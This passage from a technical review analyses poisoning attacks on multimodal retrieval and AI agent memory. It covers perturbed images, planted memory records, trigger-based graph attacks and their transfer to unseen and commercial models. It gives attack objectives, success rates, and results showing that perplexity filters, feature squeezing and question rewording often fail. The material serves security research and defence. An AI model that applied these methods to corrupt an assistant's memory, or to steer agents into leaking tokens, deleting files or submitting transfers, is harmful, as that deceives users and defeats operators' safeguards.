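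If memory stores photographs, pixel noise can still affect retrieval through an image's vector, whereas retrieval from a text store depends only on the words. For example, if an attack caused a photo of pasta to be captioned as fruit, the caption would come up when the user asks, "Have I eaten enough fruit this week?" but probably not for "When did I last eat pasta?", so the attack would also hide the true meal.

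Noise in a raw photograph has to mislead the generator each time the photograph is retrieved, so a new generator might interpret the image correctly and end the attack. False text avoids this problem because any generator can read it. Written instructions are more reliable than noise but less reliable than false text, because a generator may read them and still not follow them.

### LUCID, which alters only the user's pictures

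Bouzidi and colleagues tested their attack, LUCID, in two situations. The attacker changes pictures that a user shares with an assistant but can't edit the conversation.

In the first, which they call in-context poisoning, the user and assistant have already discussed the picture, and the attacker replaces it with an altered version. The text still refers to pasta, but the stored picture now resembles fruit to a vision model. In the second, out-of-context injection, the altered picture arrives with a neutral message on a new topic, such as a request to check a meal against the user's allergies. Nothing in the text identifies the dish, so comparing it with the picture would reveal no conflict.

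LUCID first chooses a target picture from a large public collection, using a score for each candidate:

S = Φ_R + 2Φ_contra − 0.5Φ_C

Φ_R estimates how highly the candidate would rank in a search for the user's question. Φ_contra is higher when the candidate's caption is closer to a wrong answer than to the right one, and Φ_C penalises similarity to the right answer. Contradiction has double weight because a picture that is easy to retrieve is no use to the attacker if it agrees with the truth.

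The attacker then perturbs the user's picture x to produce x′, which should resemble the target picture x* and its caption c*:

maximise L_OT(x′, x*) + λ · cos(E_img(x′), E_txt(c*))

L_OT rewards similarity to the target in both overall content and local detail. The other term pulls the image towards the attacker's caption. E_img and E_txt are CLIP's image and text encoders. The optimisation ran for 1,000 steps on three public versions of CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

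LUCID needs no access to the victim's models, but its score for choosing a target uses the question the user will ask and the correct answer. Each picture also took 10 to 15 minutes to prepare on one graphics card. This delay is a serious obstacle for software that must alter a photograph between the camera and the assistant, though not for pictures posted on a web page in advance.

### Results from five memory systems

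All the systems in the table used GPT-4o to write answers. "Retrieved" is the share of questions for which the search returned the altered record. ASR is the share for which the response resembled the attacker's target picture (in-context poisoning) or contained the false claim (out-of-context injection).

| System | What it stores | In-context: retrieved | In-context: ASR | Out-of-context: retrieved | Out-of-context: ASR |
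|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | Pictures and text in a flat list | 91.7% | 81.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| UniversalRAG | Pictures and text, with a model choosing which kind to search | 89.2% | 79.3% | 93.8% | 56.3% |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from a description of each picture | 69.5% | 61.8% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| AUGUSTUS | A graph of pictures and text, tagged with keywords | 54.4% | 48.3% | 62.5% | 43.8% |
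| NGMemory | A graph of pictures and text, linked by similarity | 41.9% | 37.2% | 100% | 81.3% |

The in-context ASR is about 89% of the retrieval rate in every row. Memory format therefore affected this measure almost entirely through retrieval, and what happened after retrieval depended on the generator. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o in UniversalRAG, the search returned the altered record for 80.8% of questions, but the ASR was 6.0%. The measure is also close to retrieval by design, and in a control that used the real, unperturbed target picture, the ASR equalled the retrieval rate by construction.

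The loss of correct answers is a better measure of harm, and it was much smaller, at 16.7 to 17.5 points. Bouzidi and colleagues say this is because many questions could be answered from the conversation's text. That doesn't explain why NGMemory lost as much as MuRAG even though it retrieved the altered record less than half as often. A likely reason is that the attack replaced the genuine picture, so a question that depended on it would fail whether or not the search returned the false one.

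Two other details make the in-context results less certain. Bouzidi and colleagues give UniversalRAG's ASR with GPT-4o as 79.3% in one place and 89.2% in another. Their detailed procedure also rewrites the caption stored with the picture, putting the wrong answer at its start and end. Some of the effect may therefore come from the text, which an attacker who can change only pixels couldn't edit directly.

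The out-of-context results for GPT-4o seem to come from only 16 questions per system, since every ASR is a multiple of one sixteenth. NGMemory's ASR would then be higher than MuRAG's by a single question, 13 against 12, and the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 57% to 93% for NGMemory and from 18% to 61% for Mem0. In another test, with GPT-4o-mini, the four systems other than Mem0 ranged only from 36% to 40%.

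The out-of-context test also left the assistant's reply to the altered picture blank. In real use, the assistant would answer the question about allergies at once and probably save its answer. The saved reply would contradict the false memory if the assistant recognised the Parmesan; otherwise, the harm would begin immediately.

### Why the graph memory ranked both last and first

NGMemory saves each turn as a node in a graph and links it to earlier nodes whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.6. A search finds the nodes closest to the question, then follows links to neighbours that are similar enough to it, up to ten nodes in total.

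In-context poisoning replaces an existing record with an altered picture, so the picture is only as easy to find as that record was. Even without an attack, NGMemory returned relevant evidence for only 43.1% of questions, compared with 68.4% to 72.1% for the other systems. Under attack, it returned the altered record for 41.9%. *Mem-Gallery* (Bei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the conversations, also reports that NGMemory recovered less of the relevant evidence in its top five results than MuRAG did, 61.9% against 75.1%.

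Out-of-context injection creates a record on a subject the conversation hasn't covered, and the test question asks about that picture. The record therefore has few competitors, and NGMemory retrieved it every time. Bouzidi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the retrieval rates. If it is right, NGMemory's graph neither protected the system from in-context injection nor made it more vulnerable to out-of-context injection, and its low in-context score mostly reflects poor recall.

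Format has a clearer effect in AUGUSTUS. Half of its search score comes from keywords that a model extracts from the text, and changing an image's pixels can't add them. AUGUSTUS had the lowest retrieval rate in the out-of-context test.

Mem0 might seem to show what happens when a system discards the picture, because it turns each one into a description and then extracts facts. But the set-up included an option to attach the original picture again when answering, so the result may not isolate the effect of text-only storage. (LUCID's success also varied with the retrieval encoder, and blurring pictures before captioning weakened it.)

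To test whether the effect fades, Bouzidi and colleagues added harmless turns between the attack and the question. With zero, three and six extra turns, the attack success rate was 45%, 55% and 50% on NGMemory, and 65%, 45% and 75% on UniversalRAG. They conclude that UniversalRAG becomes more vulnerable with time, but its rate fell before it rose, and every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 questions. The attack still worked after six extra turns, but the experiment didn't test weeks of use.

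### Five text formats over many sessions

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *MemoryDojo*, though only with text. They placed one malicious passage in material that an agent read during its first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each sequence had 3 to 35 tasks in the same area, such as banking or travel. The results are relevant to images because a false caption or fact is also text once the system has saved it.

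The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The last two columns give the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the "tuned" column, a model had rewritten the passage to suit the particular memory system.

| System | Format | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, original passage | Acted on, tuned passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
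| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | Core memory plus a larger archive | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | Relations between things | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Mem0 was the only system that often failed to save the passage, apparently because a model chose which facts to keep. Graphiti nearly always saved the passage but seldom returned it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the passage word for word, but the search returned only short relations that omitted it. A poisoned record can therefore remain intact in a store without having any effect until a change to the search makes it retrievable.

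The ranking changed when the agent began with about 48 earlier conversations in memory and worked on a mixture of tasks. The passage influenced 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM and none with Letta, which had been the most vulnerable to the tuned passage. Letta always gives the model a small core memory, and older material may have kept the malicious passage out of it. An attack may therefore work much better on a new assistant than on one with years of records.

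After acting on the passage, an agent could also save a record of what it had done, and that record could bring the malicious instruction back later, even if the original were deleted. With the tuned passage in A-MEM, about 63% of the later tasks that retrieved the attack retrieved at least one such record.

### A graph whose links carry the instruction

A graph also lets an attacker split an attack across records. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) targets web agents, which read screenshots of pages and choose what to click or type. The agents use their current screenshot to search a graph of past pictures and text.

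The attacker adds a small group of linked records to that graph. One holds a screenshot containing a visual trigger, a pattern the attacker will also place on a page the agent visits later. Another states the attacker's task in plain text. A third holds a picture that uses pixel noise and faint writing to encourage the agent to put its memory before the user's request. When the trigger appears, the search returns the matching screenshot, and the links bring in the other records even though they don't resemble the page. The attacker can change the task by replacing only the plain-text record.

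The attacker optimises the trigger τ to reduce

(1/N) Σ d(φ(q_i + τ), C) − λ · d(C, C_raw)

Here q_i + τ is an ordinary screenshot with the trigger added, φ is the retriever's image encoder and d is distance. C is the average vector of the screenshots with the trigger, and C_raw is the average without it. The first term pulls the vectors of the triggered screenshots together, and the second pushes them away from those of normal screenshots. Further terms control the trigger's appearance and keep its vectors away from existing memories. While a hub image is moved to where users' questions already are, MemVenom moves the agent's query to an unusual place where the attacker's record is stored. The record therefore does not interfere with normal use.

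An ablation with SeeAct, a web agent, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model shows how much each part contributed.

| What the malicious records contain | Retrieved | Acted on, once retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 96.2% | 76.5% | 73.6% |
| Text and faint writing in a picture | 96.2% | 88.2% | 84.9% |
| Text, faint writing and pixel noise | 96.2% | 97.7% | 94.0% |

Without the screenshot that matches the trigger, the search never returned the malicious records. Once the records were retrieved, plain text alone produced most of the effect.

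The researchers tested four actions on local pages with fake data. The next table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 both retrieved the malicious memory and carried out the action.

| Action | SeeAct | LiteWebAgent | ReAct-style agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a decoy page | 80.0% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Submit a transfer at a fake bank | 28.6% | 75.2% | 34.8% |
| Copy a secret token into a form | 92.7% | 94.4% | 22.5% |
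| Delete a file | 87.8% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

The same model submitted the transfer far more often in LiteWebAgent than in the other two agents. Retrieval was above 97% for all three, so the difference arose after retrieval, presumably from how each agent presents memory to the model and turns the model's output into actions.

MemVenom assumes more access than LUCID does. Its attacker writes records directly into memory before the agent starts work, which skips the saving stage, and must also get the trigger onto a page the agent visits. The trigger's objective uses the retriever's image encoder and the vectors of stored memories, although Zhang and colleagues call the attack black-box. Their evidence that the attack leaves normal work unaffected is thin, because normal success rates before the attack ranged from 11.8% to 47.1% and move in steps of one seventeenth, so a change of six points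 is probably one task.

### How eager saving and automatic loading increase exposure

How a system decides what to save and when to load it can matter as much as the memory format. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways text agents write to long-term memory. The lunch examples here are invented.

| What starts the save | What decides the content | How a false lunch could get in |
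|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself | Small print in the photograph asks for the meal to be saved as dairy-free |
| A standing rule to keep useful information | The model's judgement | The assistant notes that the user eats fruit for lunch |
| A full context window or the end of a session | The model that condenses the conversation | The summary includes the false meal |
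| A completed task that could be repeated | The model's account of how it did the task | A meal-planning routine includes the "safe" dish |

They tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saved the malicious content in 66.7% of cases on average, and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once the content was in memory, it influenced a related later session 64.7% of the time on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw. Combining these stages for each kind of attack gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. (One of the six attacks does not apply to OpenClaw, which doesn't write reusable procedures.)

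Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in memory policy. HERMES has a looser rule about what to keep, and it condenses memory after only 2,200 characters, so an attacker can easily trigger a save. It also loads its memory into every new session automatically, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The explanation is plausible, particularly since both agents used the same model, but the study did not change one policy at a time within a single agent. In some test cases, the agent also received the malicious material as a labelled block of text rather than through a tool.

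HERMES and OpenClaw differed most in how often they saved false statements that contained no instruction. HERMES saved these in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%. An altered lunch photograph that produces the caption "a bowl of fruit" belongs in this group because the caption contains no instruction and appears to be a useful fact.

According to *MemForm* (2026), an agent that stores every episode in full avoids attacks on how a system chooses what to keep and on the order in which it merges records. Fabricated evidence still works, because the agent stores it along with everything else.

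Retrieval settings affect the corruption rate even when the stored records stay the same. A separate paper also named MemPoison, by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), tested Mem0 with 500 past records. Searching by vector similarity alone gave a corruption rate of about 21%. Adding keyword search raised it to at least 38%, so an operator who adds keyword search to improve recall may also make planted text easier to find.

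Replacing pictures with captions also lowers accuracy. Bei and colleagues compared systems that kept the pictures with text-only memory systems given high-quality captions written by GPT-5.1. MuRAG, which kept the pictures, had an overall F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best text-only system. On questions about finding a particular picture, the scores were 0.88 and 0.79. Deleting the original images would remove pixel noise from the store but lose some of that accuracy, and any false caption the noise had already produced would remain.

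## Whether poisoned images work on models the attacker has not seen

An attacker who gets an image into someone else's store usually doesn't know which embedding model indexed it or which generator will read it. The attacker therefore prepares the image on other models and hopes it transfers, meaning that it has the same effect on models not used to make it.

To work on an unseen retrieval system, a poisoned image must still rank in the top-k under a different embedding model and still make a different generator give the attacker's answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose an image reaches the top-k under half of the embedding models in use and misleads 60% of the generators. If the two outcomes are independent, the attack works on about 30% of systems.

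Shereen and colleagues tested poisoned page images aimed at one question and found that the attack failed when the attacker had only the victim's retriever or only its generator. With the right retriever but the wrong generator, the page ranked first in 76% of cases and in the top five in 98%, but the answer's similarity to the attacker's target was 0.45, no better than in a failed attack. With the right generator but the wrong retriever, the similarity was 0.85, but the search never returned the page.

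### Preparing one image on several models

Models trained separately can share weaknesses because they learn from similar data in similar ways. Bouzidi and colleagues expect transfer to be strongest when the surrogate and the victim share an architecture or a training objective. With a single surrogate, though, the optimisation may exploit a quirk that no other model has. Attackers therefore often use a surrogate ensemble, a group of public models on which they optimise one image. For a page image, Shereen and colleagues add up the losses:

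L = λ_R Σ_i L_R(E_i) + λ_G Σ_j L_G(G_j)

This is the joint objective of the white-box attack, with the retrieval loss summed over the surrogate retrievers E_i and the generation loss over the surrogate generators G_j. An ensemble can help because the victim's models may be in it, or because a pattern that works on all its members may also work on a model outside it.

A simple sum can hide a poor result on one surrogate behind very good results on two others. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore give more weight at each step to the surrogates on which the image is furthest from its target. A more recent attack subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the surrogates. It scores each image as μ − λσ², where μ is the image's average similarity to the target across the surrogates and σ² is the variance. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates, and another has 0.68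 on all three. The first has the higher average, 0.70, but with λ set to 1 its score drops to 0.62, below the second image's 0.68. The second image is the safer choice if the victim's model could as easily resemble the third surrogate as the first two.

### Page images that failed on unseen models

The table gives the black-box results of Shereen and colleagues for one question and five starting pages, so each page counts for 0.20. An answer similarity of about 0.46 means the attack had no effect.

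| How the attacker made the page | Ranked first | In the top five | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on a different retriever and generator | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Ensemble without the victim's models | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble with the victim's models, CLIP-L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.81 |
| The same, ColPali | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.74 |
| The same, GME | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
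| Drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash, no optimisation | 0.60 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Drawn by GPT-5, no optimisation | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.40 | About 0.6 to 0.9 |

The GME row weakens the evidence from the first two rows that pixel noise doesn't transfer. Even when GME was in the ensemble, the page never ranked first and only one of the five reached the top five. If an attack fails on the models it was optimised for, its failure on other models is little evidence about whether a successful attack would transfer. The ensembles were also small, since the study used only three retrievers and three generators.

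The pages that needed no optimisation did better. Shereen and colleagues suggest this is because the pages contained readable text, which both kinds of model can interpret. But neither image generator made pages that reliably met both conditions. Every Gemini page reached the top five but had almost no effect on the answer. GPT-5's pages often produced an answer close to the attacker's, but only two of its five pages reached the top five.

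Generated pages also failed when a single page was meant to work for five related questions. The page reached the top five results 8% of the time and had no effect on the answers. With two unrelated questions, each with its own false answer, the page reached the top five 68% of the time, and the answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to the false ones, perhaps because a page has room for two separate statements. No black-box method produced a page that worked for every question, apart from occasional successes against CLIP-L when the ensemble included it.

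### Attacks that did carry over

In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha and colleagues optimised false image-text pairs on CLIP and planted them in systems that used other retrievers. They report that the localized attack, which targets one question at a time, transfers "across four different retrievers", but the experiments name only three, one of which is CLIP itself. That leaves two unseen retrievers, OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and SigLIP, which has a different training objective. On both, the attack roughly halved how often the system found the genuine evidence.

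Much of this success didn't depend on the noise. The table compares the plain made-up pictures with the same pictures after optimisation on CLIP. The questions came from MMQA, and the system passed one item to LLaVA, the generator.

| Picture | Retriever | Poisoned pair retrieved | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | CLIP | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Plain | OpenCLIP | 44.8% | 27.2% |
| With noise made on CLIP | CLIP | 88.8% | 56.8% |
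| With noise made on CLIP | OpenCLIP | 52.8% | 32.8% |

On CLIP, the noise added 53 points to retrieval. On OpenCLIP it added only 8. The plain pictures lost nothing in the move.

In a second set of pairs, a weaker language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the captions from which the pictures were made. These pairs were poorer, and without added noise OpenCLIP retrieved only 24.8% of them. Noise made using CLIP raised that to 69.6%, so a perturbation can clearly transfer between closely related models. The attacker's answer still appeared only 32.0% of the time, about the same as with the better captions. The globalized attack, which uses one hub-like image for all questions, transferred less well, and Ha and colleagues found that its embedding shifted substantially from one model to the next.

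For LUCID, the attack on agent memory, Bouzidi and colleagues made the altered pictures on three versions of CLIP, while most of the memory systems they attacked used GME as the retriever. In a test on three of those systems, the search returned the altered record at least 80% of the time with GME, and the attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. With SigLIP, the search returned the record only 15% to 45% of the time on two of the systems, AUGUSTUS and NGMemory.

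Text may account for much of these retrieval figures, since each record also holds the user's message. When Bouzidi and colleagues filtered out the false captions as a defence, the graph memories still returned the records, and the researchers attribute this to the text of the conversation turn. They give no retrieval rate for the same record with an unaltered picture, so it is hard to tell how much the noise contributed.

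The evidence on generators is cleaner. The next table shows how often each generator repeated the false claim with UniversalRAG as the memory system. The last column is a control in which the attacker's target picture went into memory undisguised, with its own caption.

| Generator | Altered picture | Undisguised target picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 56.3% |
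| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 43.8% |

All five models were outside the ensemble. Except in the GPT-4o-mini row, each figure seems to come from 16 questions, so GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4o by four questions. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is especially uncertain, because the model almost never followed the altered images in the in-context version of the attack.

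### Hub images on other encoders

Zhang and colleagues tested hubs on encoders whose gradients the attacker could not access. In one version, the attacker prepared the hub on other encoders, using a separate centroid for each because every model has its own vector space. In the other, the attacker had no surrogate encoder but could send pictures to the victim's embedding model, as with a commercial service, and learn how close each came to the centroid. The attacker made random changes to square patches of the picture and kept those that moved it closer to the centroid, using up to 100,000 queries per hub. The table shows the share of MS COCO captions for which the hub ranked first.

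| Victim's encoder | Full access | Made on other encoders | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The two successes are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because ImageBind and the OpenCLIP model are probably near-copies, and a hub that works on one should work on the other. ImageBind's developers took its image and text encoders from an OpenCLIP vision transformer, and on the clean store the two models ranked the right photograph first for 48.4% and 48.5% of captions.

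ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, was the easiest encoder to attack with full access and the hardest to attack by transfer, so a failed transfer attack doesn't show that an encoder is robust.

Hubs built using only queries to the embedding model rarely ranked first, but they ranked in the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions, compared with 0.2% for an average image in that store. An attacker who can afford 100,000 calls to an embedding service could therefore do real harm to a system that passes on the top ten images.

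### Commercial models in September 2026

The best evidence that pixel noise can affect commercial generators comes from O-Attack, which Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published in September in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. The attack starts with a source picture, such as one of a butterfly, and a target picture, such as one of a person asleep among cats. The attacker perturbs the source so that three versions of CLIP place it near the target picture and the target's captions, and away from the source's own captions.

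Earlier methods compared only the final layer of each surrogate. Nie and colleagues measured how similarly different models represent the same pictures, and found that some slightly earlier layers of CLIP matched those of a victim model, InternVL 3.5, more closely than the final layers did. O-Attack therefore averages over several late layers. It also crops the picture differently at each step and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, which discourages patterns that depend on one exact state of one model.

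To score LUCID, Nie and colleagues had the victim model describe both the altered picture and the target, and counted a success if a language model rated the descriptions more than 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, LUCID's success rate averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and a low of 62.3% on MiMo V2.5. FOA-Attack, which LUCID builds on, averaged 44.0% on the same ten models. The noise also reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 identified as unsafe when asked, from 76.3% to 9.1%.

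They also varied the conditions on six of the models.

| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Budget of 8/255 | 47.7% |
| Budget of 12/255 | 67.3% |
| Budget of 16/255 | 81.4% |
| One surrogate, at 16/255 | 60.0% |
| Two surrogates | 70.3% or 74.9%, depending on the pair |
| Three surrogates | 81.4% |
| Four surrogates | 82.2% |

The fourth surrogate added almost nothing, perhaps because all four were versions of CLIP.

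Some of these victims were not their makers' strongest models. Nie and colleagues cite the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The generators in the other studies are much older. Ha and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat, Shereen and colleagues used open models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and LUCID's five victims date from 2024 and 2025. Attacks of this kind can look more effective when tested on older models. O-Attack succeeded on 95.5% of pictures with LLaVA 1.6 but 49.2% with Seed 2.0. Newer models are not necessarily safe, though, since O-Attack succeeded on more than 60% of pictures with most of the 2026 models.

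### Why the results differ

Shereen and colleagues allowed a perturbation budget of 8/255, while LUCID, the hubs and O-Attack all had 16/255. The smaller budget may have contributed to their success rate of zero, but it can't explain it alone. Halving O-Attack's budget to 8/255 lowered its success rate by about 34 points, but the attack still worked on nearly half the pictures.

The amount of optimization probably explains some of the remaining difference. Shereen and colleagues ran 250 steps, against 1,000 for LUCID and the hubs, and their update rule has no random cropping. O-Attack ran only 300 steps, but each step used ten random views of the picture. Using three views instead of ten lowered its success rate from 81.4% to 71.7%.

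A larger difference is what the image has to make the generator do. The generation loss of Shereen and colleagues rewards one exact sentence, whose probability depends on one generator's parameters. O-Attack only has to make the victim model recognize a different scene, which many models represent in a similar way. Its scoring is also lenient. In the butterfly example, the victim models all described somebody in bed with cats but gave different numbers of cats, and this still counts as a success.

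The contents of the store also matter, and they seem to be the main reason for the sharpest conflict, over GME. In the experiments of Shereen and colleagues, GME never retrieved a page poisoned with noise made on other models, yet in LUCID it retrieved records altered with CLIP-made noise at least 80% of the time. Shereen and colleagues' poisoned pages started as irrelevant pages and had to outrank a genuine page that answered the question. A LUCID record was usually the only one on its subject, came with text, and was tested with a question about its own picture. The noise was quite possibly no more effective against GME in one study than in the other.

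Encoders also differ in how closely they resemble the surrogates. Noise made on CLIP worked on CLIP's close relatives but less well on SigLIP, and hubs transferred between vision transformers but not to a ResNet. ColPali and GME, which were built from larger vision-language models to handle documents, resemble CLIP-L even less.

### How far a single-image result applies to retrieval

O-Attack has no retrieval step. Each victim model received only one altered picture and a request to describe it or answer a question about it. The 77.1% is therefore an estimate of transfer to unseen generators under easy conditions. In a complete system, the picture would also have to survive any resizing or compression before storage, be retrieved, and still work alongside the other evidence in the top-k.

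Getting the image retrieved may be the easier step for an attacker when the retriever resembles CLIP. O-Attack moves the image's CLIP embedding towards those of the target's captions, much as a retrieval attack does, so a text query about the target scene would probably retrieve the image. Nobody has tested this, and the results above give little reason to expect it to work on a page retriever.

The need to change only one detail is a harder obstacle. To make the assistant in the pump example answer "blue", the noise must change the colour of one valve and leave the rest of pump 4 recognisable. O-Attack replaces one scene with another. In its other test, on questions about pictures, average accuracy on six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, but the test counted any wrong answer, whether or not the attacker chose it. LUCID comes closest to testing the whole chain, but it too replaces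 the picture's entire subject.

### Noise or visible falsehood

An attacker who can add any picture to a store can plant a picture of the false scene itself, without using noise. The control column in the LUCID table gives results for this approach. The undisguised picture was about as persuasive as the disguised one, doing better with two generators, worse with two and equally well with one. Noise hides the false scene from people, but it makes the attack depend on models the attacker can't inspect.

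On present evidence, visible false content transfers best. The plain pairs of Ha and colleagues did as well on OpenCLIP as on CLIP, without being optimised for either. Edited photographs misled all six generators in the Vis-Poison tests, including closed models from 2026, at similar rates. This is because any competent encoder will still recognise pump 4 in a photograph with a recoloured valve, and any competent generator can read the colour. Better models should do both more reliably, so an upgrade that happens to break a perturbation would not stop an edited photograph from working.

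Noise that suggests a broad scene ranks second, with strong evidence for generators but little for retrievers. Readable text on a generated page is harder to rank because the evidence covers only one question and five pages, and those pages tended to meet only one of the two conditions. Noise tuned to produce an exact sentence has the weakest record, since no such page worked on a system whose models were not used in the optimisation. However, that test used a small budget and a short optimisation, and an attacker with the newer methods might do better.

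## Whether defences built for text retrieval protect collections of images

Operators of text RAG systems have several defences against poisoned documents, most of which need no retraining. Each relies on an assumption about what poisoned text looks like or how much of it there is, and that assumption may not hold for images. Most of the results below are for attackers who didn't expect the defence, and an attacker who prepares for a particular defence can often defeat it.

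### Filtering out unnatural text

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. For a text of n words, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | earlier words))

where p is the probability the model gave each word before reading it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, while a string of random characters can score in the thousands. Operators use the measure to discard strange documents. The filter works against attackers who search for odd strings that push a document up the rankings, because those strings read like nonsense.

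A store of page screenshots has no text to score for fluency. An operator could extract the words with OCR, but a perturbed page has the same words as the original. Captioned collections have text, but attackers now use language models to write the false captions, which are usually as fluent as true ones.

Ha and colleagues tested a version of the perplexity filter that scores the system's answers instead of the stored captions. When they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any answer given before the attack, the filter caught nothing. This is expected when an attack changes the colour of a dress from black to white, since both are ordinary answers. When they lowered the threshold to the average, the filter flagged 24% to 33% of the poisoned cases and 31% to 33% of the clean ones, so it could not distinguish them. Filtering the captions might work slightly better, but there is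 little reason to expect that.

They also borrowed a check from computer vision called feature squeezing, which coarsens an image and flags it if the model's prediction then changes a lot. This check also caught nothing at the higher threshold, and at the lower one it flagged clean and poisoned images about equally often. (For both detectors, the lower-threshold figures for the black-box localized attack are identical to the clean ones in every configuration, which may be a copying error.)

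A detector combining perplexity and feature squeezing caught 10.4% of black-box localized attacks and at most 4.0% of globalized attacks, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean entries. Its detection rate was highest for the attack that uses no pixel noise, so it was probably detecting something other than the perturbation.

Another check flags pairs whose caption and picture match badly. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged none of the poisoned pairs. In the localized attack, the image generator draws the picture from the false caption, so the two match. The false captions in *Hidden in the Metadata* also pass, because the attacker selects them to fit their pictures.

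### Rewording the question

Some poisoned texts contain the target question word for word. If a model rewords each question before the search, a text that depends on the exact wording may no longer be retrieved.

Most attacks on image stores depend less on exact wording, because the attacker moves an image's vector towards the question's vector, and a good embedding model gives a reworded question almost the same vector. The table shows how often the system retrieved the poisoned item before and after rewording. For the page attack, it counts only the cases where the poisoned item ranked first.

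| Attack | Retriever | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues, white-box, one question | CLIP-L | 100% | 100% |
| The same | GME | 60% to 80% | 80% |
| The same | ColPali | 40% to 60% | 20% |
| Ha and colleagues, localized, black-box | CLIP | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| Ha and colleagues, localized, retriever known | CLIP | 88.8% | 85.6% |
| *Hidden in the Metadata*, MMQA | CLIP | 40.4% | 40.9% |
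| *Hidden in the Metadata*, WebQA | CLIP | 89.1% | 89.3% |

The only large drop is on ColPali, in the white-box attack on a single question in the collection of 1,000 pages about AI. With InternVL3 or SmolVLM as the generator, the share of poisoned pages ranked first fell from 0.60 to 0.20, and with Qwen it fell from 0.40 to 0.20. There were only five starting pages, so the larger drop is from three pages to one. On GME with Qwen, one more page ranked first after the rewording. ColPali might well be more sensitive to wording, since MaxSim matches each word separately and the attacker had fitted the page to the old words, but a change of two pages is weak evidence.

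Shereen and colleagues report that rewording didn't change the effect on answers either, but their tables suggest that it weakened the effect. The answers' average similarity to the attacker's target was 0.60 after rewording, compared with 0.87 before, and it was lower for all nine combinations of retriever and generator. The two tests may have used different target answers, though. One result after rewording is −0.09, whereas attacks that failed in the original test still scored about 0.46.

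The answers changed little in the other two studies. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, the ASR changed by at most 4.5 percentage points in any of 16 combinations of questions, retriever and generator. In the tests by Ha and colleagues, the rate at which the localized attack produced the attacker's answer fell by up to about seven points, and rose slightly in one configuration.

Rewording the questions also makes ordinary searches a little worse. Before any attack, ColPali ranked the right page first for 67% of the original questions and 61% of the reworded ones, while GME did so for 58% and 51%.

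### Retrieving more items

Knowledge expansion means passing more results to the generator, in the hope that genuine items will outnumber poisoned ones. It doesn't change the ranking, unlike the corrections for hub images. It relies on the attacker having planted fewer items than the system retrieves and on the generator following the majority. An attacker who plants five pairs per question can still take every place when the system retrieves five results.

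Shereen and colleagues planted only one page, so the assumption favours the defender in their test. They raised the number of retrieved pages from one to five, with SmolVLM as the generator. With CLIP-L as the retriever, the answer's similarity to the attacker's target fell from 1.00 to −0.05 in the attack on one question and from 0.93 to −0.02 in the attack on every question. With GME, it fell from 0.56 to −0.11 in the one-question attack. The one-question attack on ColPali had already failed with one retrieved page.

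This is a strong result against perturbed pages. CLIP-L almost always returned the poisoned page among its top five, so the page must usually have reached the generator and had no effect. It probably had no effect because the attacker had tuned the pixels for a prompt with no other images. If so, the result is weaker evidence about a plain false photograph, which doesn't need such tuning. The Vis-Poison photographs, for example, lost little of their effect when other images accompanied them, though those images were probably unrelated to the question.

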